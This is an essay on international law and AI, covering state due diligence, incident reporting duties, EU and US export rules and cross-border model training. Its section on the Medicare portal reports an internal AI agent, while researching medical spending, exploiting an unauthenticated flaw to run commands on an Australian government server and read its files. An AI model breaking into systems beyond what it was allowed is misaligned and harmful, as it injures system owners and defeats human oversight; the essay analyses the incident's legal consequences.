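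The Corfu Channel case shows that a state's responsibility can depend on what its government knew. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. Britain couldn't prove who had laid the mines, and in 1949 the International Court of Justice refused to hold Albania responsible merely because they were in its waters. But Albania controlled the coast, so Britain couldn't easily look for witnesses there. The court therefore allowed Britain to prove Albania's knowledge with circumstantial evidence, provided that it left no room for reasonable doubt.

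Albania had watched the channel closely, and its lookouts would have seen anyone laying mines. The court concluded that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the approaching ships. It based the duty to warn partly on every state's obligation not to "knowingly" allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights.

In the same judgment, the judges held unanimously that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty. Three weeks after the explosions, the Royal Navy had swept the channel for mines without Albania's permission, partly to collect evidence. Britain had a good claim and no police force to enforce it, but it still had no right to act on its own in Albanian territory.

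The Trail Smelter case concerned an ordinary business, a plant that extracted metal from ore at Trail, British Columbia, about seven miles from the American border. Its sulphur dioxide drifted down the valley and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. Canada and the United States sent the dispute to three arbitrators, who in 1938 awarded the United States $78,000 and ordered a trial period of monitoring.

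In its final decision, in 1941, the Trail Smelter tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, to cause injury by fumes in another state, when the consequences are serious and the evidence is "clear and convincing". The tribunal also set lasting limits on the smelter's emissions and varied those limits with the season and the weather.

The Albanian government was at fault because it knew of a danger and gave no warning. The Trail arbitrators paid much less attention to how careful Canada had been. In *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence*, Oyarzábal (2026) suggests separating the ideas by starting with the obligation not to allow harmful activities, which environmental law develops into a principle of prevention. Due diligence would then be the standard for judging whether a state has done enough to comply.

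Oyarzábal is a member of the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts that drafts statements of international law. He points out that a duty based on territory does not fit cyberspace well. He also argues that a state with greater technical abilities should be expected to know more, and that courts should take each state's capacities into account. Under that approach, a country with large AI companies and expert agencies would have to do more than one that only buys AI products.

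Other lawyers doubt that there is any free-standing duty of care. McDonald (2019), then a legal adviser at the British Foreign Office, argues that due diligence may form part of a particular rule of international law, depending on what that rule says. On this view, a government's carelessness breaches international law only if a specific rule required it to take care. The International Law Commission has not settled the matter. Its members debated a first report by Ridings in the summer of 2026, and its *Due diligence in international law* (2026) lists the topic as work in progress.

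### How the Trail Smelter tribunal borrowed from American law

The Trail arbitrators used the domestic analogy in a more careful form than most. They reasoned roughly as follows:

1. The treaty that set up the tribunal told them to apply American law and practice on similar questions, as well as international law.
2. International law already required states to protect one another from injurious acts by private persons, but it did not tell them how much smoke counts as an injury.
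3. They found no international decision on air pollution, and none on water pollution either.
4. The United States Supreme Court had decided several such cases between American states, or between a state and polluters across its border.
5. It was reasonable to follow those decisions unless international law contained a contrary rule, or the decisions depended on limits that the American Constitution places on the states.
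6. Neither exception applied, so the arbitrators adopted the Supreme Court's approach.

The Trail tribunal took its threshold from American decisions. Missouri complained that Chicago's sewage was spreading typhoid down the Mississippi, but lost in 1906 because it couldn't prove the connection. A year later Georgia won a case against two companies in Tennessee whose sulphur fumes were destroying its forests and orchards. New York lost a sewage case against New Jersey in 1921 because its evidence was not "clear and convincing", a standard the Trail tribunal repeated in almost the same words.

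Georgia is a better model for Canada than a householder is. Like Canada, Georgia governs a territory and speaks for the people who live there, so the arbitrators avoided the weakest step in the domestic analogy, which is treating states like persons. They borrowed a rule from the Supreme Court but did not have its compulsory jurisdiction. The Court can hear a case against Illinois without Illinois's consent, but the tribunal could judge Canada only because Canada had agreed.

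The test in the fifth step was also useful. Sulphur dioxide damages an orchard in the same way on either side of a border, whatever constitution applies, so the reason for limiting Tennessee's smoke also applied to Canada's. If Tennessee had instead accepted the limits in exchange for free trade with Georgia, there would have been no reason to impose them on Canada, which had no such bargain with Washington State.

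Canada's consent is probably the best defence of the tribunal's use of American precedents, but it also means the case proves less than its fame suggests. Most countries have never agreed to be judged by American precedents. Without a treaty like Canada's, a tribunal would need evidence from many legal systems.

### When a principle at home becomes law between states

Courts treat "general principles of law" as a source of international law alongside treaties and custom, and turn to them mainly when the other sources leave a gap. The International Law Commission's *General principles of law* (2025) sets out two requirements for a principle that comes from national law. The principle must be common to the various legal systems of the world, which a tribunal would establish through a wide comparison of laws and court decisions from different regions. It must also be transposable, meaning that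 it is compatible with the international legal system and so can work between states.

The International Law Commission's *Daily Bulletin* (2026) records that the Commission adopted this text on 27 April 2026 and finished adopting its commentaries in late July. The text is not binding, but it gives courts and governments a method to follow. The Commission also recognises principles that form within the international system, without a basis in national law. These are harder to use because they are difficult to distinguish from custom.

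The duty to report serious AI incidents would fail the first step today. California and the European Union require some developers to report serious incidents to officials, but a few laws in rich jurisdictions are not a representative sample, and most of the countries in the World Internet Conference's assessment had no settled reporting arrangements. Australia had no such duty at the time of the Medicare breach, and Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* notes that the companies alone decided whether to disclose.

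A lawyer could make a stronger argument by stating the principle more broadly. Many countries make airlines, drug manufacturers and nuclear plants report dangerous failures. These rules share the idea that anyone who learns that their risky activity has gone wrong must warn those who can limit the damage. A proper survey might well find that idea in most legal systems. However, a company can't work out from so broad a principle whether an agent that reads a few program files has caused a serious incident, or whether a month's delay in giving warning is too long.

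At the second step, the domestic rule has to change. Inside a country, the company reports to a regulator that can inspect its offices and fine it. States have no such regulator above them, but one state can still warn another. The adapted rule would require a state that learns of a serious AI incident affecting another state to tell that state promptly.

This is compatible with current international law. Albania had to warn the British ships, and after Chernobyl governments agreed a treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents. The Commission's 2001 articles on transboundary harm also require states to notify one another of emergencies, but they cover only activities with harmful physical consequences, so they probably would not apply to a stolen file.

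People often write down a duty they already have in order to settle its details, so the existence of a nuclear treaty doesn't prove that there was no general duty to warn before it. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle, because a government may learn of an incident from its own military models or by spying, and it will want an exception for both.

The transposed rule also does little unless governments require their companies to report to them, since a state can't pass on information it doesn't have. For now, the duty is a proposal with some good precedents. If governments want it soon, they would do better to write a treaty than to wait for enough national laws to accumulate.

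### The Medicare portal

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament on 23 November. The agent, an internal OpenAI model without the usual safeguards of the public ones, was researching medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried the Medicare statistics portal and found that it could run instructions on the server through the public reporting page without a password.

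OpenAI says the agent read parts of the server's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. It is less clear what happened elsewhere. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) names three other agencies that may have been affected, including the Institute that the agent reportedly failed to get into.

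OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. On 10 September it emailed an address where the public can report security flaws. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, noticed the email the next afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived. The Australian government also lost some time, but OpenAI's month-long delay in reporting the breach is much harder to excuse.

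Australian law applied because the agent had broken into an Australian government system. The company being American doesn't change that, just as a shooter's location doesn't matter when he fires across a border. American law could also apply, based on the company's nationality and perhaps on territory, and American computer crime law covers some computers abroad. The democratic objection hardly applies, since Australia was only deciding who may open its own government's files.

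A prosecution would still be difficult. The basic Australian offence of unauthorised access requires a person to intend the access and know that it is unauthorised. An AI agent is not a legal person, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes a statement from OpenAI that describes "actions we did not intend". Prosecutors would have to show that the company itself had the intention, for instance through a culture that tolerated break-ins. Australian police also could not go to California to seize the records, so they would need help from OpenAI or the American authorities.

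A private company's acts count as a state's own only in special cases, such as when the state directs them. OpenAI was running its own test, so Australia would have to argue that the United States had taken too little care. That claim is weak for the breach itself. OpenAI says it didn't know until August, so it would be hard to show that American officials knew in June, or even that they should have. The breach also involved only a test file and some program settings, which is far less serious than the ruined orchards in the Trail Smelter decision.

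The Corfu Channel principle requires an act contrary to Australia's rights, though not serious damage. Governments disagree about whether merely entering another country's computers violates that country's rights, even when a state does it. France has said such entry can violate sovereignty, while Britain has denied that any specific rule forbids it. Anyone who accepts McDonald's view has to settle this question before asking whether Washington was careful enough.

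Australia has a better argument about the month after 12 August. If American law had required OpenAI to report the breach to an official, a warning could have reached Canberra within days. California's reporting law probably wouldn't have helped, because the incidents it covers mostly involve death, injury or a risk of catastrophe. The *Alabama* arbitrators would not have accepted the lack of a suitable statute as an excuse. But they were applying an agreed standard of care, and the United States has not agreed to a similar standard for AI agents.

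The United States probably owed Australia very little for what happened in June, and it is uncertain whether it was obliged to have a reporting law. Its legal position is weaker now that it knows what these agents can do. If due diligence applies here at all, it requires the United States to take reasonable steps to prevent the next break-in. Australia could not easily test any of this in court, because the International Court of Justice would need American consent to hear the case.

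Most of the aftermath has been in Australian politics. At a parliamentary hearing in October, the opposition's technology spokesman asked OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, whether the company had used AI to write its notification email. Kwon said he didn't believe so, but offered to check. TRT Haber's *OpenAI, Avustralya hükümetine yapay zeka tarafından hacklediğini bildiren maili yapay zeka ile* relays a later *Guardian Australia* report that staff had used AI for parts of the email, including wording and formatting, and that people had reviewed and sent it. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic told parliament they would welcome a law requiring them to report break-ins by their agents.

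In November the government accepted every recommendation of a rapid review it had ordered after the breach. According to Computertrends, companies will have to immediately report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour by their models. A new regulator will be able to evaluate models independently and impose penalties, and the government will consider changing the criminal law for serious cases. It plans to put these measures in a bill in 2027.

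If the bill requires companies to notify only the Australian government, and an Australian company's agent breaks into a government portal in Fiji, Fiji would have to rely on Australian officials to pass the warning on. Australia's complaint against OpenAI was that nobody had warned the government whose system it was, and the same reasoning applies to Fiji.

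## Exports: looser and stricter rules abroad than at home

International law mostly leaves governments free to decide what their companies may sell abroad, so export rules show fairly well how a government regards foreigners. The European Union lets its companies export AI systems that it bans in Europe. The United States blocks many foreign buyers from getting computer chips that any American company can order. Critics say both policies treat foreigners unfairly, and their case is stronger against the European one.

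### What the EU's bans cover

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans a few practices outright. According to *As of February 2025* (2025), a summary by the European campaign group AlgorithmWatch, these include systems that manipulate people, databases of faces scraped indiscriminately from the internet, and some kinds of social scoring (rating people on unrelated parts of their lives). Employers and schools may not use AI to infer emotions from faces, except for medical or safety reasons. A company that breaks these bans can be fined up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of its annual turnover.

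Under Article 2 of the EU AI Act, the bans apply to companies that place an AI system on the EU market or put it into service in the EU, wherever the companies are based. "Placing on the market" means making a system available there for the first time. The Act also covers organisations established in the EU that use AI, and foreign organisations if the output of their systems is used in the EU.

Suppose a Dutch company writes software that infers workers' moods from their faces. It can't sell the software to a factory in Spain, but it can sell it to one in country B without breaking the Act, because B is outside the Union market, provided the results also stay in B. The company can even develop the software for this purpose in the Netherlands, because the Act excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market. But if the factory in B used the software to rate staff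 at a Spanish branch, the ban would apply, because the Act covers foreign companies when their systems' results are used in the Union.

The law is less clear about a company that itself operates a banned system abroad. Article 2 covers AI users established in the Union without specifying where the use must happen, while Article 1 describes the Act as setting rules for use "in the Union". So the Dutch company might run a greater legal risk by monitoring its own workers in B than by selling the software to someone who monitors theirs.

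Some of the bans restrict only use. The Act forbids police to use live face recognition in public, with exceptions, but companies may sell such systems in Europe for the permitted uses. A company that exports one is therefore selling something it could also sell at home. However, Europe's limits on its use, including the approval that police generally need from a judge or an independent authority, don't apply outside Europe.

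### The export clause that lawmakers dropped

The European Parliament tried to close the gap in June 2023. Its version of the Act would also have covered providers who sold Article 5 systems outside the Union, if the provider or distributor was inside it. According to GALA (2023), an alliance of advertising lawyers, Parliament adopted its negotiating position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. The vote was on the whole Act, so it is weak evidence of how many members cared about exports.

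Parliament then had to negotiate with the Council, which represents the national governments. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) is a note its presidency wrote to prepare for the talks that December. The presidency's entry for the export clause is just "deleted". The note's explanatory pages discuss police exceptions and national security at some length but not exports. The final Act omits the clause, and it is hard to establish why the governments opposed it.

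The AI Act's legal form is probably part of the reason it contains no export ban. Kaminski and Selbst's *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* explains that the EU has only the powers its treaties give it, and that the Act belongs to a body of product safety law justified as regulation of the EU's internal market. eucrim's *Spotlight AI Act*, a report on the December deal, likewise gives the safety of AI systems on the European market as one of the law's aims. An export ban would fit poorly in such a law. But Kaminski and Selbst also list trade among the fields in which the EU has exclusive power, and since 2006 the EU has used that power to ban the export of gallows and electric chairs. The Act's legal form therefore doesn't explain why the EU has not put an AI export ban in another law.

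Lawmakers may also have expected other countries to copy the Act. According to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders*, they intended it as a blueprint for the world and relied on the "Brussels effect", the tendency of foreign companies and governments to adopt European rules because the European market is large. The journalist Bertuzzi pointed out that companies could follow the rules everywhere, follow them only for products they distribute in Europe, or not launch their products there.

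The Brussels effect is unlikely to spread a ban. When the EU requires better documentation, a company may find it cheaper to make one well-documented product for all its customers than to make two versions. But a ban leaves no European version to sell elsewhere, so the company can only stop making the product or look for customers abroad.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, amended the Act in July 2026. It changed several paragraphs of Article 2 but still added no export rule. Mondaq reports that the amendments ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people who haven't consented. The AI Act does not cover a European company that sells such a system abroad, though criminal law may.

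### The charge against Europe

In December 2023, Amnesty International's *Lawmakers reluctant to stop EU companies profiting from surveillance and abuse* accused EU lawmakers of a "flagrant double-standard", saying they presented Europe as a leader in trustworthy AI but refused to stop European companies from selling systems that violate rights elsewhere. AlgorithmWatch calls this gap a "dangerous loophole" because regulators have judged the banned systems incompatible with human rights, which are not specific to Europe.

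Amnesty's examples are French, Swedish and Dutch surveillance products used in China's mass surveillance of Uyghurs and other mainly Muslim groups, and a Dutch company's cameras used by police in occupied East Jerusalem. But cameras are also legal to sell in the Netherlands, so exporting them isn't a case of selling abroad what a company may not sell at home.

The mood-reading software is a better test. The EU bans it at work because its readings are unreliable, and because a worker who needs the job can hardly refuse to be watched. Both reasons apply in country B, and the second is stronger if jobs are scarcer there. Similarly, a government that cuts off a family's benefits because of a bad social score harms the family as much in country B as in the EU. So the reasons for both bans hold abroad, and the EU needs some other reason to allow the exports.

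### What the EU's dual-use rules catch

Another EU law, a 2021 regulation on dual-use items (products with both civilian and military uses), covers some of these sales. Exporters need a licence to send listed items out of the EU, and the list includes equipment for intercepting mobile phone traffic and systems for monitoring internet traffic.

The 2021 regulation also covers some surveillance products that aren't on the list. An exporter needs a licence if national authorities warn that a cyber-surveillance item may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. An exporter that discovers such a purpose through its own checks must tell the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence.

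A "cyber-surveillance item", however, is specially designed for covert surveillance of people through data from information and telecommunication systems. In its October 2024 guidance, the European Commission accepts that face recognition can meet this definition, depending on its design. A camera that reads pupils' moods in a classroom probably doesn't if a sign on the door discloses it, because it isn't covert. A program that scores benefit claimants from government records might not count as surveillance at all.

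The dual-use rules are therefore better than the AI Act at stopping spyware sales to a secret police force, but they do little to stop most of what Article 5 bans. They also depend on each national government to judge its own exporters, and a government may be reluctant to block a sale by a company that employs its voters.

### Pesticides

Governments have argued for decades about the export of products they ban at home, especially pesticides. European companies are allowed to make and export pesticides that farmers in the EU can't legally use. The campaign groups Public Eye and Unearthed found that in 2018 companies in the EU, which then included Britain, notified authorities of plans to export more than 81,000 tonnes of these pesticides.

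France went further than the EU. A 2018 law banned companies from producing, storing or distributing pesticides in France if the EU had rejected their active substances to protect health or the environment. The ban took effect in January 2022 and included pesticides meant only for export. The pesticide makers' association argued that this violated their freedom to do business, since other countries allowed the products and foreign competitors would supply them.

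On 31 January 2020 the French Constitutional Council, which reviews whether laws comply with the constitution, upheld the ban. It held that parliament could take into account the harm that activities in France do to the environment abroad. In the Council's view, the ban was justified even if other countries would permit the products, because it stopped companies in France from taking part in sales around the world and so, indirectly, in the resulting damage. The Council also noted that companies had more than three years to adapt.

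The decision shows only that France was allowed to pass the law, not that it had a duty to. Public Eye and Unearthed later found that France was still exporting thousands of tonnes of banned pesticides in 2022, partly because the law covered finished products but not the pure active substances. An export ban on AI systems could have the same gap. If the EU stopped a company from exporting a finished social scoring system, the company might export a general-purpose model instead and let the customer add the scoring.

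Most countries rely on a weaker arrangement called prior informed consent. Under the Rotterdam Convention, a treaty adopted in 1998, governments list hazardous chemicals and each importing country states whether it will accept them. Exporting countries must ensure that their companies comply with that decision. If a country bans a chemical that isn't on the list, it must notify the importing country before the first export. Countries add chemicals to the list by consensus, so a few governments have kept chrysotile asbestos off it for years.

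### Arguments for allowing the exports

The pesticide makers' best argument was that a foreign competitor would make the sale anyway. The philosopher Bernard Williams considered a similar problem in 1973. In his example, George, a chemist who needs work, is offered a job at a chemical weapons laboratory. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job and may develop the weapons sooner. Williams thought it mattered that George himself would be doing the work, and he argued that adding up the results leaves this out.

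A company can't appeal to its conscience quite as George can, but a legislature has to decide what it will authorise. The argument's strength also depends on the market. Chinese companies already sell good face recognition systems to many governments, so a European ban would protect few people from face recognition. A ban might protect more people from a specialised product that only a few companies make, because a rival may need years to copy it or may charge more.

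Another defence is that each country may choose its own risks. The Elcano Royal Institute reports that India looks to the AI Act for inspiration, while some civil society organisations in South Africa worry about uncritically following European approaches to digital regulation. Europeans would therefore be wrong to assume that all governments and campaigners abroad want Europe's rules.

This defence works better for pesticides than for surveillance, because a government that approves a pesticide doesn't usually use it to harm its critics. A government that buys a system to score its citizens or predict who will commit crimes may abuse the system itself, and the people it scores haven't consented. Prior informed consent would be a reasonable rule for mood-reading software in private workplaces if country B has a parliament and unions that can argue about it, but it would protect hardly anyone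 from social scoring by a dictatorship.

Exporters also argue that conditions differ between countries, which is sometimes plainly true. Many countries banned the insecticide DDT to protect wildlife, but an international treaty still allows governments to spray it against mosquitoes that carry disease. Banning DDT may lead to more deaths in a country with malaria, but has little downside in a country without it.

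Local conditions can also make a product more harmful. Farm workers in hot countries often can't afford protective suits or find them too hot to wear, so a pesticide may harm them more than it would a European farmer. For most of the systems that Article 5 bans, it is hard to think of a local need comparable to fighting malaria. The Act allows emotion recognition for medical and safety reasons, and a European exporter could offer the software abroad for the same purposes.

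None of these arguments supports a general freedom to export. The EU could reasonably ban the export of systems that governments use to control people, and require sellers of other systems to tell the importing country what Europe bans and why, but it has done neither.

### American controls on chips and models

American rules on selling AI chips are stricter abroad than at home. A university in Ohio can buy the best AI chips without a government licence, but a university in Shanghai can't get them legally. The American government is mainly concerned that the chips would help China's army and intelligence services, for instance by being used to train models that find targets or break into computer networks.

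The rules measure chips by their "total processing performance", which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H200, a chip from the American company Nvidia, does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. Since a 2023 update, the rules have required a licence to sell chips to China if they score 4,800 or more. Some smaller chips with high performance for their area also need a licence.

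In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration extended the controls to most of the world with its AI Diffusion Rule. The rule let 18 close allies, including Germany and Japan, buy chips almost freely. The administration continued to refuse sales to China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes. Every other country faced a national limit, with exceptions for small orders and approved data centre companies. Each country's limit through 2027 was a total score of 790 million, equal to about 50,000 H200s.

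The rule also required a licence to export unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure that California later used in its safety law. Companies based in the closest allied countries were exempt.

In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The Commerce Department said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. The control on weights formally lasted until November 2026.

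Controlling chips but not weights is odd if the goal is to prevent misuse. A country that resells a chip no longer has it, and ten thousand chips are hard to hide, but nobody can recall copies of a model's weights once a thief or a careless customer has made them. Controls on weights might be less necessary because developers already have a commercial reason to protect their best weights from rivals. That reason may be weaker for a company that wants to put its model in a cheap foreign data centre with poor security.

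US policy on selling chips to China changed several times in 2025. In April the administration required a licence even for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within the export limits. It relented in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from those sales. In December President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200 if the government received 25 per cent.

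The January 2026 revision put this into practice by introducing case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and have a memory bandwidth of less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, but Nvidia's newer B200, which scores about 36,000, does not. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they go to China, and the government collects its share through a 25 per cent tariff when they enter the United States.

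Three H200s together have a higher performance score than one B200, though linking chips wastes some of their performance. A limit on each chip's performance therefore does little without a limit on the number sold. Tying Chinese sales to American ones is partly meant to set that second limit. If Nvidia ships 200,000 H200s to customers in the United States, it may ship up to 100,000 to China, a third of the total for the two countries.

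The 25 per cent payment is harder to reconcile with the security argument. It doesn't make an H200 any less useful to the Chinese army, and if the chip wouldn't help the army anyway, security is no reason to restrict the sale and the payment is an ordinary tax on trade. The administration could say that the chip poses a modest risk and that the money compensates Americans for bearing it, but countries near China might bear the risk too, and they receive none of the money.

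### Promoting American AI abroad

The American government restricts some exports but promotes others. The Elcano Royal Institute describes the AI Action Plan of summer 2025 as an attempt to make American AI the global standard and to ensure that allies rely on American technology. An executive order that July required the Commerce Department to set up an American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data storage, models, security and applications, and the government can support those it selects with diplomacy and loans. The packages must still comply with export controls.

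Selling chips widely is consistent with refusing to sell them to a few hostile buyers. But some officials wanted to sell to China as well. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that the idea was to sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. He thought that slightly outdated chips would keep China dependent and take customers from Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei, whereas opponents of the sales think that each chip makes China stronger.

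If the American government encourages another country's health service to run on American chips and models and then changes its licensing policy, the health service could lose spare parts, updates or the model itself. Refusing to sell at the start would leave the country as it was, but cutting it off after persuading it to depend on American technology could injure patients. The American government would then owe that country more than it owes one it has never supplied.

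### A company that refuses Chinese customers

Private companies have also set their own restrictions. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, already kept its services out of China. In September 2025 it announced that it would also stop serving companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places where it doesn't offer its products. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore can't become a customer, even though a Singaporean company can.

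Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force companies to share data and cooperate with the intelligence services, wherever their subsidiaries operate. This is a real difference between the two companies in Singapore, but ownership is a crude test. The ban covers a subsidiary that makes children's toys, while a company that is 49 per cent Chinese-owned and works closely with the army might pass. A supplier can't easily investigate every customer, so a simple rule may be the best it can manage.

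Anthropic's other stated reason was that Chinese-controlled companies could train their own models on Claude's answers, a method known as distillation, and then compete with American developers. This concern is strategic, but preventing distillation also protects Anthropic's business, so its reasons deserve the same scrutiny as those of any seller who turns away a competitor. But the company was giving up paying customers, which is some evidence that it believed what it said about security.

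Anthropic's policy also denies access to ordinary people in China, such as a teacher in Chengdu who wants help with lesson plans and is no threat to anyone. But the Chinese government restricts what she may use too. It requires companies that offer generative AI to the public to register with the authorities, and it blocks many foreign services. If Anthropic changed its policy, she would probably still not have legal access to Claude.

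### Whether refusing foreigners is a double standard

The American controls do better on the test for a double standard than Europe's export gap does. The reason for refusing to sell the Chinese army a chip does not apply to a university in Ohio, which takes no orders from Beijing and whose computers American investigators can inspect with a warrant. Refusing to sell also usually just withholds a benefit from foreigners, whereas a European company that exports a social scoring system helps injure them, and favoring one's own citizens doesn't excuse that.

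The argument gets weaker as the buyers become more ordinary. American officials say they can't separate civilian buyers in China from military ones, because the Chinese government deliberately shares technology between them. That may justify caution about a large data centre, but hardly justifies refusing a hospital a few chips that wouldn't make much difference to any army.

The requirement that Chinese orders leave enough factory capacity for American customers simply favors Americans. That is defensible when chips are scarce, much as a country may vaccinate its own residents first. But it is not a security measure, and foreign customers are entitled to be told honestly why they have to wait.

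Beijing rejects the security argument. Chinese ministries have repeatedly accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security to hold back China's development, and Premier Li Qiang warned in July 2025 that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The accusation has some truth, since American officials talk openly about staying ahead.

China's own conduct weakens its long-standing complaint that the United States claims authority over foreign goods because of their components. In October 2025 China announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export certain products made abroad if Chinese rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, accounted for as little as 0.1 per cent of their value. It suspended the rule for a year the following month, after a trade truce with the United States. Most of the companies affected would have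 been in countries that had done nothing to China, which would weaken any defence of the rule as retaliation.

Chinese regulators have also discouraged companies from buying American chips. The *Financial Times* reported in September 2025 that they had told large technology firms to stop ordering one of Nvidia's chips. China appears to want both the right to buy American chips and a domestic industry that doesn't need them. These aims are compatible, but they make it harder to say how much the American restrictions hurt China and how much they help its chipmakers.

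Third countries have the strongest complaint, because the controls restrict them mainly to guard against what others might do. The AI Diffusion Rule put ten members of the EU among the favoured allies and left the other seventeen, including Poland and Portugal, under limits. Two European commissioners protested that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Because goods move freely within the EU, the limits might also have been easy to evade.

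After the rule was withdrawn, access to chips depended more on bargains between governments. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed two companies, one from the United Arab Emirates and one from Saudi Arabia, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips. Both companies had promised to meet security requirements, which may well be strict. But their countries are also rich and had promised large investments in the United States. A poorer country with equally good safeguards would struggle to match that offer, and if that is why it waits longer for chips, the difference in treatment has little to do with risk.

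In July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry tried to remove the reason for suspicion by requiring permits for the export or transit of American AI chips, so that its officials could stop shipments to China. The American rule of November 2026 still requires licences for Malaysia. American officials may have evidence that the permits don't work. If so, they should tell Malaysia what would work, because otherwise a country that helps to enforce American policy gets the same treatment as one that ignores it.

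## Training models in another country

A company that can't buy the chips it wants at home can sometimes train its models in a country where those chips are available. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report, four engineers from a Chinese company flew from Beijing to Malaysia in March 2025 with suitcases full of hard drives containing data for training an AI model. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre, where the engineers planned to train the model before taking it home.

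### Why training is easy to move

Training needs data, chips and engineers, which don't have to come from the same country. Much of the data usually comes from websites all over the world, and a company can send it over the internet or by plane. The engineers can start a training run and watch it from their own office. The chips have to stay in place during the run, but the company can rent them abroad. It can then copy the finished model to any country where it has customers.

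Training is easier to move to another country than most industrial work. A carmaker that wants to escape a country's factory rules has to build a factory elsewhere, while an AI developer may only need a contract with a data centre abroad. The largest training runs are harder to move because few data centres have enough chips and electricity for them.

Looser law is only one reason to train abroad. Developers also go where chips are available or power is cheap, and they may benefit from looser law without having looked for it.

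### Where a rule can attach

A government can regulate training runs on its own territory, whoever carries them out. It can regulate companies based in the country, including when they train abroad. Or it can regulate models sold in the country, which can include making the seller answer for how it trained them elsewhere.

A developer can avoid a rule that covers training done in a country by renting chips in another. A rule that covers companies headquartered in the country is harder to avoid because founders, staff and investors may not want to move, though a company can sometimes leave the training to a foreign subsidiary. To avoid a rule that covers models sold in the country, a developer has to give up its customers there. But such a rule doesn't bind a developer that never sells there, and it may not apply until the training is over.

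### Getty Images v Stability AI

Copyright law mostly applies where the copying happens, and a British case shows how much a developer can gain from that. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, is registered in the UK and had developers there. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued it in London for copying millions of pictures to train the model.

Getty had to show that at least some of the copying happened in the UK. Bird & Bird's *Stability AI defeats Getty Images copyright claims*, an account by Stability's solicitors, explains that Getty inferred this from facts such as Stability's British registration and developers. That was enough for the claim to reach trial in June 2025. But according to Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI*, Stability's witnesses then testified that all the training had used cloud servers outside the UK, and that nobody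 would have needed to download the training data to a British computer.

In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty dropped its claim about training shortly before closing submissions. The High Court's November 2025 judgment recorded Getty's admission that there was no evidence of training in the UK (Smith, 2025).

Getty may have lost this part of the case because it lacked evidence, not because no training took place in the UK. Mondaq attributes this to Stability's limited record-keeping and Getty's failure to follow up new leads properly before the trial. Usually only the developer knows where each step of the training happened, so a country that applies its law based on where training takes place should also require developers to keep records of where they train.

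McDonagh (2026), in *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law*, concludes that AI companies can train outside the UK and that UK copyright law will not apply to them. That is probably correct at present, but the court in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* didn't confirm it. When the judge formally dismissed Getty's training claim in December, she required the order to mention that Getty had abandoned it, so that no one could later suggest the court had decided the claim (Smith, 2025).

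Getty's remaining copyright argument relied on a British rule about imports. If someone brings an article into the UK, and making it there would have infringed copyright, the law can treat it as an "infringing copy" even if the maker was never in the country. A pirated DVD pressed abroad is one example. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was also an infringing copy, because training it in the UK would have involved unlawful copying.

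The judge accepted that an "article" can be intangible, such as a file. But she held that an infringing copy must have contained a copy of the original work at some point. Training on the photographs adjusted the model's parameters but didn't store the photographs in them. Getty agreed that Stable Diffusion held no copies, so the import claim failed.

The decision depended on the meaning of "copy", and it doesn't prevent British law from taking account of what happens abroad. The import rule already requires judges to consider how a product was made in another country. Parliament could probably cover AI models with a fairly small amendment.

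Other courts may also disagree about whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on. A week after the Getty judgment, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine German songs, and that this counted as reproducing them. If a model contains copies, it may infringe copyright in any country where someone distributes it, so where it was trained matters much less.

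The British judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the import claim, which she described as a pure question of law on which reasonable lawyers could differ. The case went to the Court of Appeal in 2026. Lewis Silkin does not expect a decision until 2027 (*The Manchester Creative Industries AI Summit*, 2026). If Getty wins, British copyright law will in effect cover some models that are trained abroad but offered in Britain, as well as training done in Britain.

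The same article describes a British government report from early 2026, which concluded that several stages of developing a model are likely to infringe copyright if a company carries them out in the UK without permission. The major developers tend to train elsewhere. Singapore, for example, lets companies copy lawfully accessed works to analyse them by computer, and contracts can't override that right.

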